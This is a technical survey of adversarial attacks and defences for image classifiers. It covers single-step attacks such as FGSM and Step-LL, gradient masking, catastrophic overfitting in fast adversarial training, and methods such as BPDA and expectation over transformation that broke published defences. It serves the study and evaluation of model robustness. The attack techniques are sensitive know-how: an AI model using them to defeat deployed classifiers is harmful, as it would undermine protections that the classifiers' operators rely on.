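The last term varies only within one level of the original value and is constant beyond that.

| Change $v$ | −8 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
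| $s(v)$ | −1 | 2 | 4.25 | 3 | 1.75 | 4 | 7 |

At the original value, a small increase in the pixel reduces the true class's lead. With a budget of 8, FGSM therefore moves to $v = 8$, where the lead is larger than before. The classifier makes its errors at the other end of the range, where $v$ is below about −6.7. Shorter steps, which can correct for overshoot, would not help, because the lead never drops below 1.75 in the direction FGSM moves.

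Training Inception v3 against Step-LL made the attack itself weaker. Tramèr and colleagues computed Step-LL images on the trained network and tested them on an undefended Inception v4, which misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of images computed on an undefended Inception v3. If the trained network had only learned to recognise Step-LL's perturbations, they should have fooled Inception v4 about as often as before.

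### Measurements on Inception v3

To measure how much training against Step-LL weakens the attack, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss it reached on 1,000 images with the loss a multi-step attack reached. On Inception v3, Step-LL must have reached 19% of the multi-step loss before training and 7% after it, although they write that it gets "within 19% of the optimum loss" on the undefended model and that the ratio drops to 7% on the trained one. Getting within 7% of the optimum would mean that the attack had improved, but they treat the drop as evidence that it got worse, and in their MNIST results the ratio is highest for the most nearly linear network. On Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%. Step-LL's share of the optimum loss may be lower still, since the multi-step attack may not have found the worst image.

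The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations also fell, from 0.13 on the undefended Inception v3 to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one, close to the 0 expected for unrelated directions.

A flat loss surface cannot account for the overall weakness of the attack, because the average gradient norm was 0.17 on the trained network and only 0.10 on the undefended one. Tramèr and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images and found that it curved sharply close to the original. Flatness would have been a more favourable explanation, since a network whose loss hardly changes near an image is robust there. Some images may still have very small gradients, which an average would not show.

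Transferred images are the clearest evidence that white-box Step-LL understates how vulnerable classifiers trained against it are. The trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 26.6% of white-box Step-LL images, and 36.3% of Step-LL images computed on an undefended Inception v4. An attacker with full access to a network can also submit images made on another one, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transferred attack has missed errors. The trained Inception ResNet v2 likewise misclassified 21.4% of white-box Step-LL images and 31.0% of those computed on Inception v4.

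In another test, the researchers took 500 correctly classified images and searched for up to 100 adversarial perturbations of each, all aligned with the gradient and at right angles to one another. On the undefended Inception v3, they found more than 50 for 30% of the images. On the trained network, at budgets of 10 and above, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others. An image with a count of zero can still be vulnerable, since the method searches only along the gradient and Iter-LL fooled the trained network on nearly every image.

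### Starting from a random point

If the loss surface is misleading mainly close to the original image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this in R+Step-LL, which spends part of the budget, α, on a random step:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' - (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y_{LL})\big).$$

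$\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is independent normal noise on every pixel value, so the first step moves each value up or down by α at random. R+FGSM uses the true label and adds the second step instead of subtracting it. Together, the two steps change each pixel value by at most ε, and each attack computes only one gradient.

The researchers set α to half of ε. A pixel value moves by the full ε if the random step and the gradient step go in the same direction, and returns to its original value if they go in opposite directions, so about half the values end up unchanged. On a linear loss, this attack would change the loss on average only half as much as an ordinary single step, so any advantage has to come from a more useful gradient at the point the random step reaches.

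The error rates at ε = 16/256 show a large advantage on the trained Inception v3:

| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step Iter-LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the trained Inception v3, R+Step-LL beat two-step Iter-LL, which computes two gradients. Both attacks finish with a gradient step of the same size, but Iter-LL also follows the gradient for the first half of the attack, while R+Step-LL moves in a random direction. The network's gradient was therefore worse than a random direction for that first half. On the trained Inception ResNet v2, two-step Iter-LL remained stronger.

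The same result occurs with the one-pixel classifier. R+FGSM's random half-step moves the pixel to −4 or 4 with equal probability, and at both points the lead shrinks as the pixel value falls. The attack therefore lowers the pixel by another 4, which succeeds if it started from −4 and reaches −8, but fails if it started from 4 and returns to the original value. A two-step attack with steps of 4 always moves up to 4 and then back, so it never succeeds.

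Tramèr and colleagues found similar effects on MNIST. They trained five networks with FGSM at ε = 0.3, using predicted labels to prevent label leaking. The first two numeric columns give FGSM's loss as a share of a multi-step attack's loss, and the others give error rates on the trained networks.

| Network | Loss share, undefended | Loss share, trained | FGSM | R+FGSM | Strongest transferred FGSM |
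|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B | 25% | 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 23% | 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C | 25% | 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D | 49% | 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

Network B is the exception. It has input dropout, which blanks out random pixels during training, and the researchers think this made the training perturbations more varied. When they removed it, R+FGSM caused more than nine times as many errors as FGSM. Input dropout helped the other designs only marginally, and the researchers left it out of their ImageNet experiments because earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy there.

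R+FGSM can become misleading in the same way once a developer trains against it. Tramèr and colleagues trained network A on R+FGSM images for 100 epochs. Its accuracy was above 90% under R+FGSM but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

### Training on perturbations from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, computes some of the perturbations on other networks whose weights stay fixed. For each batch, the developer chooses at random between the network in training and one of the fixed networks, and replaces half the images with Step-LL images computed on the chosen network. Training cannot weaken the perturbations from a fixed network, so the network in training can lower its loss on those images only by classifying them correctly.

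The researchers then transferred five kinds of attack from three networks not used in the training, and from those three combined. The last column gives the highest error rate that any of these 20 attacks caused.

| Network | Source of training perturbations | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
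| Inception v3 | Itself and 2 others | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and 3 others | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and 2 others | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training reduced the damage from transferred attacks but slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. It also reduced gradient masking. Step-LL reached 13% and 18% of the multi-step loss on the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, up from 7%, and the two-step attack was again stronger than R+Step-LL. The researchers attribute the higher error rate under white-box Step-LL to the smaller share of training images computed on the network itself, which was a quarter of the Step-LL images when there were three other sources. The higher error rate does not mean that ensemble training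 made the networks less robust overall.

Ensemble adversarial training gave no real protection against an attacker with access to the network. White-box R+Step-LL and Iter-LL caused about as many errors as they did on the Inception v3 trained only on its own Step-LL images. The evidence that the method protects against transferred attacks is stronger, but it dates from 2017. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 placed first among 70 entries in the opening round of that year's NIPS competition on defences, with 95.3% accuracy. The competition used a deliberately easy set of images, on which the network scored 97.9% without an attack. Tramèr and colleagues derived a theoretical bound on the error from future transferred attacks, but it helps only if those attacks are not much stronger than the ones used in training.

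### Catastrophic overfitting

Tramèr and colleagues measured gradient masking in finished networks. Later researchers tracked robustness during training and found that it can disappear suddenly. *SORA* credits *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) with identifying this failure in single-step training. The failure became known as catastrophic overfitting.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Saving the network every 25 batches showed that the collapse took only about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% and the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A developer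 who monitored only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would have thought that training was going well.

A short multi-step attack did not reveal the problem either. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the network. Three such steps can move a pixel value at most 6/255 from where the attack starts, so they may stay within the region where the gradient is misleading.

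The network lost its robustness at different times on different images. Of the images it had classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be those where the true class had the smallest lead to begin with. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

### The first remedies

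To prevent the collapse, Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point within the budget, took the gradient step from there and clipped the total change back to the budget. R+FGSM is similar, but it divides the budget between the two steps in advance, so it doesn't need the clipping. Random starts worked in some settings, but not reliably.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tried to prevent the loss surface from curving in the first place. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradient at an image disagrees with the gradient at a nearby random point. One can write the penalty as

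$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x, y),\ \nabla_x L(x + \eta, y)\big),$$

where η is random noise within the budget. On a linear loss the two gradients are the same and the penalty is zero. Training becomes much slower, because the developer has to compute additional gradients and then adjust the weights to bring them into line.

*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge et al., 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which avoids that drawback by using stronger noise. Pan and Yao say it draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget, and *SORA* adds that it skips the clipping step. Some training images can therefore lie outside the budget. This is acceptable in training, but a tester who used the same code as an attack would overstate the number of errors within the budget.

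Random starts and GradAlign can also stop working at larger budgets. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with three runs for each method. Every run with either method collapsed. The final networks had 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, but under FGSM they had about 77% with random starts and about 70% with GradAlign.

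### Competing explanations

Researchers agree that the loss surface becomes distorted around the images but disagree about why. Lin's 2025 thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, based partly on papers from 2023 and 2024, emphasises "abnormal adversarial examples". These are images on which the attack lowers the loss it was supposed to raise. In the one-pixel classifier, the FGSM image is abnormal because it increases the true class's lead from 3 to 7. Lin argues that training on such images further distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. In Lin's experiments, suppressing them prevented the collapse.

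That result does not settle whether abnormal examples start the collapse or are an early symptom of it. *SORA* attributes most abnormal examples to epsilon overfitting caused by training with a fixed step size. On this view, varying the step size should remove the cause, while suppressing abnormal examples treats one of its effects. Lin also proposes a more general mechanism, in which the network comes to depend on "pseudo-robust shortcuts". Lin's method disrupts these shortcuts by perturbing the weights during training.

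Zhao and colleagues compare the shortcut to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images so that the network learns to associate it with a particular class. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for each true class. To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised new perturbations for resembling it. At 16/255, this raised the final accuracy under ten-step PGD of random-start training from 0% to 34.0%. The idea also fits He and colleagues' random-label experiment, in which collapsed networks often predicted whatever label had gone into the perturbation.

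The penalty experiment has another possible explanation, however. Pushing perturbations away from their class average also makes them more varied, which, according to *SORA*, should help even if there were no trigger. Zhao and colleagues' account is also complicated by their own plots, where the perturbations for different classes were clearly separate in a stable network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small component of the perturbation. That may be true, but the overlap is then weak evidence for a trigger.

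The collapsed networks also had a few weights far from their layer's average. Penalizing these outliers kept all three runs stable at 16/255, with a final accuracy of 36.2% under ten-step PGD. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent the loss of robustness, and clipping the outliers left training unstable. The stable networks had only 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, so preventing the collapse does not by itself produce much robustness at this perturbation size.

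Pan looks for the cause in how the weights move. During training, Pan kept a running average of the weights, $\bar{w}$, as well as the current weights $w$, and measured networks along the line between them:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

After the collapse, the network with averaged weights still had 44% to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Moving from the average to the current weights removed 69% to 77% of that robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. To fix this, Pan replaces the weights with their average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than eight percentage points below its best value.

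This account conflicts with the idea that the network collapses because using information in the perturbation lowers its loss. Pan found that the collapsed weights had no better training loss than the averaged ones. Label smoothing might reconcile the two. The networks were trained with a smoothing factor of 0.4, which under the usual definition gives the true class a target probability of 0.64 on CIFAR-10. The smoothed loss cannot fall below about 1.44, while assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. Smoothing also penalises very confident predictions, even correct ones. A network could therefore become much more accurate on FGSM images without a comparable fall in its loss.

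Pan's remedy also fails on plain FGSM training, where Pan measured the collapse closely. The averaged weights eventually drift too, and with no limit on resets, the method made 68 of them in 100 epochs. Pan's argument for averaging assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, but Pan concedes that it has one in plain FGSM training. Something must then be pushing the weights, which could be a learned trigger or a fixed step size. The resets worked only with a training method that Pan designed to keep the averaged network robust. With that method, two of four runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, although only one run triggered any. Pan calculates that four successes would still be consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

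The accounts are most consistent on the warning signs. *SORA* compares the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the altered image. The second gradient takes almost no extra computation because training already backpropagates the loss on that image. In one FGSM run, the similarity between the two gradients began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. Pan compared the direction of the training attack with that of PGD and saw their similarity decline over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Measuring once per epoch would miss both signals.

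*SORA* uses its comparison to control the attack. Each pixel value gets a random step between zero and a maximum $\alpha^*$, which the method adjusts after every batch:

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}\right).$$

Here $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_{\max}$ are constants, and $v$ is a running average of $\mathrm{sign}(g)^\top g' / \|g\|_1$, where $g$ is the gradient at the starting point and $g'$ is the gradient at the altered image. On a linear loss the two gradients are equal, so $v$ approaches 1 and the method allows its largest steps. When the gradients start to differ, the steps get smaller.

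### How the remedies compare

Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark gives the fairest comparison because it used the same conditions for every method. All the networks below were trained and tested with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with the standard deviation where it exceeds two percentage points.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 training time |
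|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% ± 3.8 | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random starts | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 21.4% ± 2.2 | 16.3% | 1,902 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 5,612 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 1,941 s |
| N-AAER | 47.4% | 22.7% | 8.7% ± 11.7 | 1,864 s |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% ± 3.3 | 10.2% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 2,605 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 7,027 s |

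N-FGSM closely matched GradAlign on both CIFAR datasets in about a third of the time and did better on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. GradAlign took 35,944 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, longer than the PGD training it was meant to replace. N-AAER, which penalises abnormal examples, did worse than N-FGSM on all three datasets, and its results varied widely on Tiny-ImageNet. Suppressing abnormal examples may prevent a collapse in some settings, but these results do not suggest it is enough in general.

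NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and adversarial images. It did very well on CIFAR-10 but badly on the other two datasets, so success on CIFAR-10 doesn't reliably predict success on harder tasks. LIET, which removes label information during training, performed nearly as well as PGD training on all three datasets with less than half the computation. Pan helped design both LIET and the benchmark, so independent replication would make that result more convincing.

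PGD with weight averaging is the right comparison for these methods because Pan and Yao say that they applied weight averaging to every method. The benchmark has a separate entry for plain PGD training, which suggests that plain PGD training did not use weight averaging. Several single-step methods would look clearly superior if compared with that entry's 44.3% on CIFAR-10.

The benchmark's selection method can hide a collapse. Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that had the highest validation accuracy under ten-step PGD, so a network that collapses late in training still gets the score of an earlier version. This is probably why plain FGSM has 37.3% accuracy in the table rather than close to zero. Zhao and colleagues report both the best and the final version. With random starts at 16/255, the best had 12.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and the final had 0%.

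Ten-step PGD can also select a network that only appears robust. ELLE, a method that penalises nonlinearity in the loss, averaged 50.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 percentage points over three runs. This spread suggests that two networks had normal robustness and the third had almost none. SSAT, a method based on a theoretical analysis of catastrophic overfitting, had a consistent gap, with 51.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 38.3% under AutoAttack. In a later experiment, Pan saw one collapsed network keep a high validation score under ten-step PGD although it was no longer robust on the test images.

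## What the two attacks show about other kinds of defence

FGSM and Step-LL can also fail against classifiers that were not trained to resist them. Some defences make the gradient zero, wrong or random by design, so an attack that relies on one gradient finds few errors even when many exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call these "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, to distinguish them from the gradient masking that a network learns during training. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly under the conditions set in the original papers.

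### Extremely confident classifiers

Defensive distillation produces a classifier with very large logits. The developer first trains a network whose logits are divided by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax. The developer then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first network's probabilities, again at temperature $T$. After training, the developer sets the temperature back to 1. Because the second network was trained with its logits divided by $T$, they are about $T$ times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average at $T = 100$, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

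FGSM rarely fools a network trained with defensive distillation. In Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), it fooled an ordinary MNIST classifier on 88.0% of images at ε = 0.3, but fooled a classifier distilled at $T = 100$ on fewer than 1.5%.

Rounding can explain a failure like this. Suppose the network classifies an image correctly, and the true class's logit is Δ higher than that of its only serious rival, $r$. The gradient that FGSM uses is then approximately

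$$\nabla_x J(x, y) \approx (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + p_r \nabla_x z_r, \qquad p_r \approx e^{-\Delta}.$$

Standard softmax code first subtracts the largest logit from every logit, so the sum it divides by is $1 + e^{-\Delta}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below $2^{-24}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once Δ exceeds $24 \ln 2$, or about 16.6, the computer therefore stores $p_y$ as 1, and the first term of the gradient vanishes. The second term stays nonzero at larger Δ, because 32-bit arithmetic can represent numbers much closer to 0 than to 1. The smallest positive one is $2^{-149}$, so $p_r$ reaches zero when Δ is about $149 \ln 2$, or 103.3. The gradient may vanish sooner, since backpropagation multiplies $p_r$ by the network's weights, which are often small.

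Yu and colleagues give the same limit of 103.28 for 32-bit numbers in their 2025 analysis. They also give 16.64, but as the point at which 16-bit numbers reach zero. This equals the 32-bit rounding limit only because both depend on $2^{-24}$.

Between the two limits, FGSM can move a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose raising one pixel value increases the true class's logit at a rate of 5 and the rival's at a rate of 3. The attacker should lower that value, because doing so reduces the true class's logit more than the rival's. But at Δ = 20 only the rival's term is left in the gradient, so FGSM raises the value. Above the second limit, the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image.

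Step-LL should avoid this problem, because on a confident network its direction is close to $\nabla_x(z_{LL} - z_y)$, with a weight near 1. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' formula for a targeted attack that has not yet succeeded, where the coefficient on the gap between the two highest logits is the top class's probability minus the target's. However, their experiments used only untargeted attacks.

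The closest experiment suggests the opposite. Carlini and Wagner tried a single targeted step, which is Step-LL with a free choice of target, on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack failed, which they attribute to gradients that were almost always zero. The way the code computed the loss may have caused the zeros. If a program computes the target's probability and then takes its logarithm, the probability can round to zero, and the gradient is lost. Computing the loss directly from the logits preserves the gradient.

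Rounding cannot be the whole explanation, though. Dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax made L-BFGS work again, but the single targeted step still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. They counted an attack as successful only if the network predicted the target class, which is a harder test than most users of Step-LL set. Even on an ordinary MNIST network, with ε as large as necessary, a single step made the network predict a randomly chosen target class on only 42% of images. None of these papers reports how often Step-LL makes a distilled network give any wrong answer.

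Stronger attacks showed that distillation had added almost no robustness. Carlini and Wagner's attacks compare logits directly and succeeded on every image. For the easiest target class, their L∞ attack needed an average change of 0.14 on the distilled MNIST network and 0.13 on the ordinary one. Their *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) modified an older attack that limits how many pixels may change, dividing the logits by $T$ and making two other small changes. The original attack succeeded on 0.45% of images, while the modified version reached its target on 96.4%.

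### Saturated hidden units

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, tested the effect of rounding on FGSM itself. The defence they examined comes from Nayebi and Ganguli's *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017). It adds a training penalty that pushes hidden units to the flat parts of their response curves, where a small change in input has almost no effect. Brendel and Bethge trained small networks with this penalty and measured their accuracy:

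| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM with a repaired gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | Not tested |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| Rectified linear, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | Not tested |
| Rectified linear, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

On the saturated sigmoid network, the gradient was exactly zero at every pixel for 97.9% of the images, so FGSM did not change them. It succeeded on 62% of the rest. To get a nonzero gradient, the researchers computed it on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids, then tested the resulting images on the original network. In the rectified linear network, the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down the last layer's outputs instead.

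Step-LL could help with the rectified linear network but probably not with the sigmoid one, because the sigmoid network's gradient disappears in the hidden layers, and backpropagation has to pass through those layers whatever the loss. Consistent with this, Nayebi and Ganguli failed to fool the saturated sigmoid network in most cases, even when they used up to 1,000 iterations of L-BFGS to push images towards a chosen wrong class. Brendel and Bethge had to rebuild the networks without the original code, so they do not claim to have proved that rounding caused the original result.

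Multi-step attacks can suffer from rounding too. Yu and colleagues therefore divide the logits by the gap between the two largest ones before computing the loss:

$$L(z, y) = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{t\,z}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}},\ y\right).$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two largest logits, and the attack treats the divisor as a constant. With $t = 1$, the two largest scaled logits always differ by 1. The 2025 version chooses a new $t$ at each step to keep rounding errors small. Against neural level sets, a CIFAR-10 defence, 100-step PGD left 79.1% accuracy with the ordinary loss and 40.1% with the scaled loss. On the other fourteen CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the scaled loss lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points.

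Dividing the logits corrects both terms, but switching to 64-bit arithmetic is a less complete remedy. With 64-bit arithmetic, the rival's probability reaches zero at a gap of 744 instead of 103, but $p_y$ still rounds to 1 at a gap of about 37.

### Compression, blur and denoising

Some defences alter every image before the network classifies it. Blurring is differentiable, so the tester can backpropagate through it. JPEG compression rounds the numbers it stores, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the tester can't usefully backpropagate through it. The tester can ignore the compression and compute the gradient on the network alone, but the attack then targets a different classifier from the one being tested.

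The photographs that Kurakin and colleagues took of printed adversarial images show how much that can matter. They computed the attacks without allowing for the printer or camera, and then counted how many successes the photograph undid. A success here is an image that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The table gives the share of successes that became correct again in the photograph, for randomly chosen images:

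| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iter-LL | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Photography reversed the ranking of the attacks. At ε = 16, accuracy under Iter-LL rose from 1.0% on the digital images to 60.0% on the photographs, while accuracy under FGSM stayed at about 36%. A tester who had used only Iter-LL would have greatly overestimated the protection that photographing an image gave. Each experiment began with 102 images, and FGSM had only about 50 successes at ε = 16, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 12.5% and 72.2% is much too large to be due to chance.

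In a second experiment, the researchers used only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence. Printing and photographing these images undid 87.5% of the Iter-LL successes at ε = 16 and only 5.1% of the FGSM ones, although one might expect high-confidence images to survive better. The researchers suggest that multi-step attacks reach high confidence through fine adjustments between pixels, which printing and photographing destroy.

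Kurakin and colleagues did not test Step-LL in this study, and we cannot infer its result from the others. Iter-LL differs from FGSM in the number of steps and the choice of target. The basic iterative method takes many steps without a target, and its result of 40.4% lies between those of FGSM and Iter-LL, so both differences may matter.

The researchers also applied simple digital transformations to 1,000 images attacked at ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successes of FGSM and the basic iterative method, and fewer than 20% of Iter-LL's. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the multi-step attacks' successes. FGSM images withstood the transformations best overall. No transformation undid every success, even though the attacks weren't designed to withstand any of them.

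### Attacking through the transformation

Athalye and colleagues did make allowance for the transformation. Write $g$ for the transformation and $f$ for the network, so that the defended classifier is $f(g(x))$. A useful transformation leaves the picture looking much the same, so $g(x)$ is close to $x$ and its slope is roughly 1. The attacker can therefore run the image through the real transformation and then backpropagate as if the transformation had changed nothing:

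$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}.$$

They named this method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker compresses the current image, computes the network's gradient at the compressed version, and applies the step to the uncompressed one. If $g$ has a better smooth stand-in than "no change", the attacker can use its slope instead. The stand-in should replace $g$ only in the backward pass, because when the researchers also used one in the forward pass, the attack either failed or became much less effective.

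Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against four of the five ImageNet transformations that Guo and colleagues had proposed, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels. They broke the fifth, cropping and rescaling, by averaging gradients over different crops. The strongest of the five had kept over 60% accuracy in the original tests, but they reduced that to 0% at the smallest perturbation size in the original paper. They also attacked PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards a more typical one before classifying it. Its developers had thought it impractical to compute a gradient through that process, and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 9%. Defense-GAN, which is similar, is the defence they broke only partly, with an attack that succeeded on 45% of MNIST images.

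Thermometer encoding is especially relevant to FGSM because its designers wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The designers built a special multi-step attack for the encoded values, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% at the same ε by using a smooth approximation of the encoding.

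When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, accuracy under their white-box attack was 80%. Adversarial images generated on another adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%, so the white-box attack had clearly missed errors. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

FGSM and Step-LL can also use BPDA by taking their one gradient at the transformed image. This is a better test than attacking the bare network, but a high score would still be weak evidence of robustness, because both attacks take only one step. Each approximated gradient is slightly wrong, and Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack to average out the errors.

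### Random resizing, padding and pruning

A classifier can also make random changes each time it runs. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each ImageNet picture from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position on a blank square of 331 pixels. This allows 12,528 different arrangements. They tested 5,000 images that all their networks classified correctly beforehand, and computed the attacks on the bare networks:

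| Attack | Inception v3, bare | Inception v3, randomised | Ensemble-trained network, bare | Ensemble-trained network, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 99.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 84.4% | 95.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 90.2% | 94.3% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0% | 96.9% | 0.9% | 98.8% |

The ensemble-trained network is an Inception ResNet v2 trained with Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training. Xie and colleagues did not test Step-LL.

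FGSM looks like the strongest attack on the randomised classifiers, although it is the weakest on the bare ones. The comparison is unfair to the two multi-step attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the bare network. Their images therefore tend to land just across a class boundary, and a slight resizing can move them back. The FGSM results in the ensemble-trained column also call for caution, because accuracy on the bare network rises from 84.4% to 90.2% as ε grows, which true robust accuracy cannot do.

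FGSM hardly improved when the attacker knew about the defence. In one experiment, the attacker included the resizing and padding in the gradient computation but used a single fixed arrangement. At ε = 2, this lowered accuracy on the randomised Inception v3 only from 65.1% to 63.8%. A perturbation computed for one arrangement does not necessarily work for another.

Suppose that one entry of the gradient averages 1 over all the random arrangements, but varies between them in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. The sign from a single draw is right only 58% of the time, compared with 74% for an average over 10 draws and 98% for an average over 100. Because FGSM keeps only the sign, using a single draw would waste most of the step.

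Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients in this way, using a method called expectation over transformation. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big],$$

where $t$ is a random transformation. At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, averages their gradients and moves the image in the resulting direction. Xie and colleagues had considered an attack on all 12,528 arrangements computationally impossible, and their strongest attack, which used a small fixed set, left 32.8% accuracy. With fresh random draws at each step, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031. They counted an image as fooled only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

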